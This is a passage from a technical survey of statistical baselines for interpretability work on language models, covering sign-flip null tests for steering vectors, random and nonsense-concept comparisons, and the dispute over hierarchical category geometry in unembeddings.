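However, other evidence suggests that vectors of this kind may not target sycophancy itself. The researchers built vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from a new set of examples and tested them on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They scored each model's answers in two ways, which gave four results. Answers to the mistaken user improved in all four, but answers to the correct user got worse in three. A vector that simply makes the model contradict people would have the same effect. The comparison uses no random directions, so leakage can't affect it.

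Failures of specificity also occur with directions that aren't sign flips. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steers two models with vectors for particular tasks. In Llama, the target task's vector has a normalized effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions reach at most 0.09. In Qwen, the target task's vector scores 0.54, but three structured comparison directions score between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scores only 0.18, so the Qwen vector would have looked specific if that had been the only control.

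### Leakage does not make the test invalid

A test is valid if its false alarm rate is no higher than intended. For sign flips, this requires exchangeability within each pair. If the labels were meaningless, the real vector would then rank among the top 1 percent of draws about 1 percent of the time, no matter how closely the draws align with it. Leakage affects the test's power, the probability of detecting a real effect. *SteerCheck* therefore keeps its original verdict and uses the cosines only to explain what that verdict can show.

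*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) states that the false alarm rate stays within its limit, even in small samples, if the contributions are independent and each is symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. In large samples, an average of zero is enough.

Real prompt pairs can violate this condition for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. In one of the sets used in *SteerCheck*, every preferred answer begins with "No" and every rejected answer begins with "Yes". The differences would then share a "No minus Yes" component even if the model had no representation of sycophancy, and a significant result might reflect only that component. The cosine between flipped and real vectors would not reveal this problem.

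Statisticians have seen valid tests lose power in this way. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, estimate how many real patterns a table of data contains by comparing it with copies in which every entry has a random sign. They prove a limit on false alarms when the noise is symmetric. But in simulations, enough of a strong pattern survives the flips to raise the apparent noise level, which can hide a weaker pattern. When the first pattern had strength 20, the method found it in all 100 runs and never reported too many patterns. It found a second pattern of strength 4.5 in only 61 percent of runs, although that pattern was well above the noise. It always found the second pattern once its strength reached 6.

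*A comprehensive evaluation of SAM, the SAM R-package* (Zhang, 2007) discusses a similar problem in gene expression studies. When a gene really differs between two conditions, shuffling its measurements gives null scores that are too spread out. Including those scores in the null distribution can make researchers overestimate how many of their discoveries are false.

### Removing the concept from the null

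*Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) uncovers hidden patterns by estimating the strong one and subtracting it before looking for others. The equivalent for concept vectors would be to subtract the mean difference from every pair before flipping. In the earlier example, this leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4), so the flipped averages are perpendicular to the real vector. Giving half the pairs a positive sign and half a negative sign has the same effect, because anything common to all pairs cancels.

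*SteerCheck* uses balanced signs in a later experiment, with eight of each in every block of 16 pairs. A vector for switching from English to French passes all the tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector against toxic language passes in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. So a steering vector can beat a null built from the same pairs, even at the strict threshold. But balancing removes only the first term in the formula for A², so the flipped vectors can still align with the real one if the pairs vary a lot along it.

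Balancing also weakens the guarantee against false alarms. The real labelling gives every pair the same sign, so it isn't one of the balanced labellings, and the argument that it is equally likely to take any rank no longer applies. Subtracting the mean weakens the guarantee in a similar way. Both methods also remove confounds such as text length from the null, just as subtracting the group means removes them from the null for covariance-matched draws.

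A researcher who only wants to know whether the labels matter can keep the ordinary flips and compare lengths. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes the original test, which Ronald Fisher applied in 1935 to Charles Darwin's paired measurements of crossed and self-fertilized plants. Fisher's statistic was the sum of the differences, which retains their size. In the example with 100 pairs, the real mean has length 3 and a flipped mean typically has length 0.5. This difference clearly distinguishes the real labels from flipped ones, but scaling both means to the same length removes it.

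Comparing vectors from separate samples also retains it. Braun and colleagues find that steering vectors built from 200 to 500 examples of the same behaviour have pairwise cosines above 0.99. Using more examples makes the real direction more certain but doesn't narrow the sign-randomized null.

### Why a cosine test can understate surprise

A researcher might test the cosine between an honesty vector and a politeness vector by flipping signs in both sets of pairs. If the real cosine is ρ, and the flipped vectors have cosines x₁ and x₂ with their originals, leakage alone gives the flipped vectors a cosine of x₁x₂ρ with each other. If x₁ and x₂ each have the spread measured for the sycophancy vector, this product has a standard deviation of 0.577² × ρ, or about a third of ρ.

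The null therefore widens in proportion to the cosine under test, so the z-score can't exceed about 3, whether the real cosine is 0.15 or 0.9. If the researcher flips only one set of pairs and keeps the other vector fixed, the limit is 1/0.577, or about 1.7. Other chance variation widens the null further and lowers both limits.

Leakage affects the p-value less than the z-score. Leakage alone can reproduce the full cosine only if both flipped vectors coincide with the real ones, which is rare. But a few draws come close, and a little extra variation can push their cosines past the observed value, as may have happened with the four draws in *SteerCheck*.

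The problem is worst for the clearest concepts. Braun and colleagues compared 36 behaviours and found that steering works best when the individual pair differences point in nearly the same direction as their mean. A is closely related to that agreement. If all differences have the same length, A is the root mean square of their cosines with the mean. A concept with consistent pairs therefore tends to produce both a better steering vector and a wider null distribution, so *SteerCheck* recommends reporting A and the distribution of cosines with the real vector next to any such p-value. Computing both requires only the stored activations.

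### A cosine of 0.3 with 73 percent of the effect

The table groups the 960 random directions by their cosine with the real vector and gives each group's average effect as a percentage of the real vector's effect.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Number of directions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 54% |
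| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

Directions perpendicular to the real vector have 29 percent of its effect, and directions with a cosine of 0.30 to it have 73 percent. So if the real vector beats isotropic directions, that shows only that it works better than directions nearly perpendicular to it. Many directions about 70 degrees from it would also beat isotropic directions.

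The effect at cosine 0 can't come from a remaining component of the concept. Isotropic draws include opposite directions equally often, so any effect that reverses with the direction would average to zero. But their average effect is 26.5 percent of the real vector's, which means disturbing this layer in almost any direction makes the answers less sycophantic. The formula for small disturbances predicts no such shift, so these disturbances are too large for it to be accurate.

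Comparing opposite directions removes the general shift. Half the difference between the effects at cosines of 0.12 and −0.12 is 15 percent of the same quantity for the real vector and its exact opposite. It is 53 percent at ±0.49 and 93 percent at about ±0.89. So the part of the effect that depends on direction is roughly proportional to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.30, the general shift would make up more than half of the total effect. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the groups mix three kinds of direction that differ in more than their cosines.

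Even a rough proportionality need not hold for directions chosen in other ways. In a separate test, the researchers built directions with a known cosine to g, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The sycophancy vector has a cosine of 0.15 with g. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 to g had an average effect of 4.27, slightly more than the sycophancy vector's 4.23. If the rest of each direction was random, the cosine between these directions and the sycophancy vector would have been only about 0.03.

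The researchers did not plan the cosine analysis until they had seen the test results. The measurements are reliable, because the researchers could regenerate every direction exactly from the saved random seed. However, they observed the relation between cosine and effect for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) makes a broader comparison, across seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, Raj compares the real vector with 20 random directions of each kind. The real vector's effect exceeds the 97.5th percentile for isotropic directions of equal length in 105 combinations, for random directions matched on KL divergence in 92, and for sign-randomized directions in 79. Sign-randomized directions are again the hardest to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where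 the real vector's effect exceeds their 97.5th percentile in only 17 of 32 combinations. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest value, and Raj treats these counts as descriptive.

Random directions matched on KL divergence have almost no average effect in Raj's data, compared with 26.5 percent in *SteerCheck*. Scoring may explain the difference. Raj steers each behaviour both up and down and counts movement in the intended direction as positive, so a general shift would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random direction lowered the rate of the story category under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. An unsteered model is therefore not a sufficient control for a steering effect.

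Raj also tests whether the cosine between two behaviours' vectors predicts how steering with one vector affects the other behaviour. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine and effect is 0.29. It falls to 0.04 when Raj ignores the signs and compares only the sizes. A positive cosine thus makes it somewhat more likely that steering one behaviour will also increase the other, but the size of the cosine barely predicts the size of the effect.

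## Nonsense and unrelated concepts as the comparison

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector for tidiness by the same method as the honesty vector, and its cosine with the politeness vector is also 0.15. The similarity between the honesty and politeness vectors then needs no explanation specific to honesty. Running the whole extraction on other concepts, real or made up, gives a baseline that includes the method's side effects, even those the researcher hasn't thought of.

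### The procedure

To test the cosine between the honesty and politeness vectors, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose m comparison concepts before computing any cosines. They can be real concepts with no obvious link to politeness, or nonsense concepts such as lists of random words.
2. Build the examples for each concept as for honesty, with the same templates, number of examples and control texts.
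3. Extract each vector at the same layer and token position, with the same method.
4. Compute its cosine with the politeness vector, which stays fixed.
5. Count the comparison cosines that are at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by m + 1.

This gives a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that honesty is no closer to politeness than to a concept drawn from the same pool. With 19 comparison concepts, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, and a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99. Comparing all pairs among 15 concepts gives 105 cosines, but they contain less information than cosines with 105 separate concepts, because each vector is used in 14 of them. Unlike a pairing shuffle, the test works for a single pair of concepts.

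A random direction isn't computed from texts, a template or a control group, so it can't reproduce their effects. For example, a shared control group alone can raise the expected cosine to 1/2, and comparison concepts that use the same control group will show the same increase. Nonsense concepts reproduce only the effects of the method, while unrelated real concepts also reproduce whatever coherent concepts have in common, such as the generic response to an ethical instruction that dominated the Kantian and utilitarian vectors.

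### A hierarchy of perpendicular vectors

A dispute about word categories shows how nonsense concepts can change how a result is interpreted. It began with *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation.

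The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, whose unembedding vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They whitened these vectors and fitted one vector to each category with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The fitted vector is similar to the average of the vectors for the category's words.

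Their main prediction concerns a parent category, such as animal, and one of its children, such as mammal. If p is the parent's vector and c the child's, then

p · (c − p) = 0.

The mammal vector is the animal vector p plus a part perpendicular to p. This is because pushing the model toward "animal" should not make mammals more likely relative to birds, so every animal word should have the same dot product with p. The average mammal word then has the same dot product with p as the average animal word, so the difference between these averages is perpendicular to p.

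The measured cosines between p and c − p were close to 0, as predicted. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. This result is not independent evidence, because the change in logits at the final layer is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it measures the same geometry as the cosines.

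### The same picture from nonsense

Golechha and colleagues challenged these results in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on two new sets of categories. One contained emotions, including the opposites joy and sadness. They expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness vector, but the values clustered around zero. The other had five nonsense categories of about a hundred random objects each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Plots of the nonsense categories showed the same perpendicular arrangement as for animals, as did plots made with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

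They also explained why whitening would produce this pattern. In a six-dimensional space, whitening can make the vectors t₁, …, t₆ of a six-token vocabulary perpendicular and equally long. Suppose a made-up category, "blegg", contains the first three tokens, and a made-up subcategory, "lant", contains only the first. If each token vector has length 1, the blegg vector is p = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)/3 and the lant vector is c = t₁. Both c·p and p·p are 1/3, so p·(c − p) is 0 even though neither word means anything.

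Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√2,048, or 0.022. The critics concluded that the prediction holds approximately for any made-up hierarchy.

A commenter on the critique noticed another problem with both sides' plots, which is that the two vectors in each plot share data. The mammal words are among the words that define the animal vector, and the words of each nonsense category are among those that define its parent.

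### Random parents, shuffled words and split data

Park replied to an earlier version of the critique, which didn't include the untrained matrix. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several.

One baseline replaces the real parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine is then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. They are right, because p appears in both of the vectors being compared, p and c − p. If c and p are perpendicular and equally long, p·(c − p) equals −|p|², and the cosine is −0.71. Unrelated vectors should therefore give a strongly negative cosine, not one near 0. But the baseline uses categories that aren't nested, so it can't show whether meaning or nesting produces the 0 for real parents.

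The second baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words. Every category becomes a random set of vectors, but the mammal set is still contained in the animal set. With all words included, the cosine stays close to 0. Park and colleagues derive this result for categories of any size. If a parent has N words with perpendicular vectors of squared length L, then c·p and p·p both equal L/N, just as in the blegg example. The near-zero cosines in the original experiment are therefore not evidence of a hierarchy of meaning.

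To remove this effect, the researchers drew a separate 70 percent of the words for each category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The real categories still gave cosines close to 0, but the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. The shuffled cosines are negative because, with 70 percent of the words, p·p rises to L/(0.7N) while c·p is still L/N on average, which makes p·(c − p) negative. For a child with two fifths of its parent's words, the expected cosine is −0.21. Real categories largely avoid this, probably because the sampling noise is small compared with a large component that their words share.

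The split removes the shared noise, but the parent category still contains its children, as animals include mammals. A parent's average p is always the weighted average of its children's averages c, so the dot products p·(c − p), weighted by the size of each child, must average 0 for any set of categories. For example, two equally large children with averages (3, 0) and (1, 0) have a parent at (2, 0). The differences are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the dot products are 2 and −2, which average 0 even though neither difference is perpendicular to the parent. The prediction that the dot product is near 0 is informative only because it applies to each child separately.

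As the critics suspected, whitening matters, because the cosines for real categories are not close to 0 without it. But whitening alone isn't enough to bring cosines close to 0, since the shuffled words were also whitened and still had a cosine of −0.2 after the split.

The revised paper has better evidence that the model represents these categories. Words that the researchers held out when fitting a category's vector have projections close to 1 on that vector, in units of its length, while random words have projections close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words' projections are also close to 0. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird have similar vectors in the real data and nearly perpendicular ones in the shuffled data. Both results disappear when the categories become nonsense, whereas the original finding did not.

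### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

The perpendicular pattern that remained after the split may still have a simple cause. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. This tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors using only an exponential curve fitted to this decline, then repeated Park and colleagues' split-data test.

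The cosines between p and c − p were again near 0, but not exactly 0, while those for shuffled parents were far from 0. Gemma's unembedding vectors showed the same pattern. A model can therefore produce this pattern without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

This baseline explains away less of the result than the nonsense categories do, because the artificial vectors contain real information about meaning: words with related meanings occur together. The study therefore undermines only the stronger claim that the vectors are perpendicular because the model needs to change one level of a hierarchy without disturbing another. It doesn't show that the geometry is an artefact, and Nava and Wyart call the geometry real and robust.

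Researchers still report the pattern as a finding. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes three regularities in how models arrange a concept and its subtypes. The table compares these regularities with a nonsense hierarchy whose four children are perpendicular vectors of equal length and whose parent is their average.

| Cosine between | Reported | Nonsense hierarchy |
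|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Child minus parent, and parent | about 0 | 0 |
| Child minus parent, and sibling minus parent | −0.30 | −0.33 |

If the parent vectors in that study are averages over their children's examples, meaningless vectors would also produce the second and third regularities. Only the first regularity exceeds the value for nonsense concepts, and a common offset could explain the excess.

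### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

The dispute also illustrates the mistake of treating a cosine near 0 as a discovery, when random vectors would give the same result. This is the opposite of the usual mistake, in which researchers find a cosine of 0.15 surprising because they compare it with random vectors, whose cosines are almost always near 0.

Suppose the honesty and politeness vectors have a cosine of 0.01 at d = 4,096. We can't tell from this value whether the model represents the two concepts separately or the extractions failed. We would expect separate concepts to give a cosine near zero, but two vectors that represent nothing would probably give a similar value, because 80 percent of cosines lie within 0.02 of zero under the isotropic null.

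Noise can also make related concepts look unrelated. If each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.2 with its noise-free version, and the noise is independent, a true cosine of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.02.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the direction a model uses to represent a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it out. So a steering vector and a probe direction can stand for the same concept even if both are exact and their cosine is near zero. The paper also proves that this can't happen if both kinds of vector have lengths near 1, a condition that researchers would have to check.

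A near-zero cosine is more informative alongside a positive control, meaning a pair of related concepts expected to have a high cosine. Sibling categories in WordNet, such as mammal and bird, could serve as one. If their cosine were high while the cosine between mammal and furniture was near 0, and all three vectors were equally reliable, we could at least rule out that the low value came from a method that makes all concept vectors perpendicular.

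### Another emotion as the baseline

In the speech model described earlier, anger directions from different speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65. Anger and surprise directions from different speakers were almost as similar, at 0.60. Under the isotropic null, a similarity of 0.60 would be 38 standard deviations from zero.

The steering results also depend on the comparison, and all four emotion directions work when compared with random directions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* scores the model's speech with an automatic emotion classifier. On the sentences used for this control, the average probability of "neutral" is 0.60 without steering. Four random directions of the same size leave it between 0.53 and 0.60, while the four emotion directions lower it to between 0.01 and 0.13.

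Comparing the emotions with one another shows that only the happiness and sadness directions raise their own emotion more than any other. Steering toward anger produces a probability of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness, and steering toward surprise produces 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. The random control shows that the directions affect the emotion of the speech, but it can't show that each one produces the emotion it is named after.

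A linear probe on the same activations distinguishes anger from surprise with 91 percent accuracy at layer 8, on speakers it was not trained on, so the high cosines don't mean that the model confuses the emotions. The difference of means subtracts the mean activation for neutral speech from the mean for each emotion, so it keeps whatever anger, happiness and surprise have in common. Removing half of that common component from the anger direction raises the probability of anger from 0.18 to 0.29 and halves that of happiness. Removing all of it lowers the probability of anger to 0.02, so the common component is also part of what makes speech sound angry. The study covers one model and one set of recordings, and no human listeners judged the results.

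### A cosine of 1 before any computation

An extraction can also return identical vectors when there is nothing to extract. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) looks for truth directions in 14 small language models using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." It sorts factual statements into 33 categories, including official languages and manufacturers. For each category, it takes the direction along which the differences between the activations for true and false statements are largest.

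At layer 0, before the model has computed anything, all 528 pairs of the 33 directions have a cosine of 1.0000. If random directions were the baseline, these cosines would be overwhelming evidence that every category shares one truth direction.

The cause is probably the full stop that ends both sentences of every pair, because Vicidomini reads each activation at the last token. At layer 0 the activation contains only the token's embedding, so the difference between the true and false activations is zero. A routine that computes the main direction in a table of zeros still returns a default direction, which will be the same for all 33 categories.

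Vicidomini uses layer 0 as a control and correctly concludes that no category structure exists there. His main result is about the pattern of cosines between the truth directions of different categories. At the layers where truth is easiest to read, this pattern is similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for noise. At an early layer, the average correlation is only 0.03. The comparison uses the same sentences and method at each layer, so the wording is unlikely to explain the agreement between models.

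The correction divides the observed correlation by the highest correlation expected given the measurement noise. If one model's pattern has a reliability of 0.80 and another's has a reliability of 0.90, their correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85, even if the underlying patterns are identical.

The full stop also affects the directions themselves. Without it, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and the direction partly reflects which word that is. The overall truth directions with and without the full stop have a cosine of only 0.47. Comparison concepts must therefore match the tested concept even in details such as final punctuation.

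### Different ideas under one prompt

The baseline can change considerably when the items used for comparison are more closely related, as an example from text embeddings shows. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* re-examines a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. The original study counted two answers as convergent if the cosine between their embeddings exceeded 0.8, and compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to different prompts.

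Answers to different prompts have a median cosine of about 0.11, and 0.8 is at the 99.95th percentile of that distribution. But such answers differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so any writer who stays on topic would exceed this baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* instead compares answers to one prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. It separates the ideas in two ways:

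| Answers compared | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, ideas separated by clustering the embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, ideas separated by a language model reading the text | 0.70 | 20% |

In the original study, 61 percent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. This is two to three times the share for different ideas, so some convergence remains, but it is far less striking than it looks next to 0.05 percent.

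The closer baseline may include some of the effect under study, because its answers all come from language models and a shared style could raise the similarity between different ideas. Style seems to matter little when the topics differ, since answers to different prompts have a median cosine of 0.111 when they come from the same model and 0.109 when they come from different models. Testing whether style matters within a topic would require answers written by people.

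### Choosing the comparison concepts

The comparison set determines which claim the test supports. If the set for honesty and politeness contains chemistry, football and the French language, a high rank may only mean that both concepts describe how people treat one another. If it contains tact, sincerity and respect, honesty may not rank high even though its vector is close to the one for politeness. A researcher who wants to claim a specific link should use other social traits, such as courage or patience, and report the distant concepts separately.

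Nonsense concepts avoid the question of what counts as related, but their vectors are mostly noise because a list of random words has no common meaning. Noise pushes cosines toward 0, so real but unrelated concepts, whose vectors are more reliable, may have larger cosines. A researcher can compare the reliability of the two sets by building each vector twice, once from each half of the data, and measuring how closely the two versions agree.

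The words in nonsense categories should also be drawn from the model's vocabulary with a random number generator. The nonsense categories in the dispute came from a chatbot, and the published examples are nearly all concrete nouns, which could give their vectors a common component. If the real categories are nested, the nonsense ones should be too, because nesting turned out to be the property that mattered.

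### When "unrelated" concepts are related

One can object that no two real concepts are completely unrelated in a language model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align important features to encode relations and share information, rather than keeping them perpendicular. A cosine of 0.15 between politeness and tidiness might then reflect a real connection, for example that people approve of both, and treating it as background would hide that connection.

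Comparison concepts that are related to politeness make the test stricter. Suppose 10 of 100 comparison concepts are related to it and have cosines above 0.15. The p-value for honesty then can't be lower than 11/101, or 0.11, even if the other 90 cosines are near zero. Removing the 10 because their cosines are high would guarantee a lower p-value, so the researcher has to exclude related concepts by a rule that doesn't use the cosines, such as distance in WordNet or human ratings.

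Using both nonsense and real concepts helps locate the source of a cosine similarity. If the nonsense vectors also have cosines around 0.15 with politeness, the method alone can explain the result for honesty. If the nonsense vectors stay near 0 and are about as reliable as the real vectors, but tidiness, courage and patience reach 0.15, the similarity comes from something the real concepts or their example texts share. The link between honesty and politeness may then be real but not specific to those two concepts.

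The researcher can also measure relatedness on a scale instead of sorting concepts into related and unrelated. Park and colleagues find that categories closer together in WordNet tend to have vectors with higher cosine similarity. For honesty and politeness, people could rate how related many concepts are to politeness, and the researcher could check whether each concept's cosine with politeness rises with its rating. Honesty would stand out if its cosine were higher than those of concepts with similar ratings.
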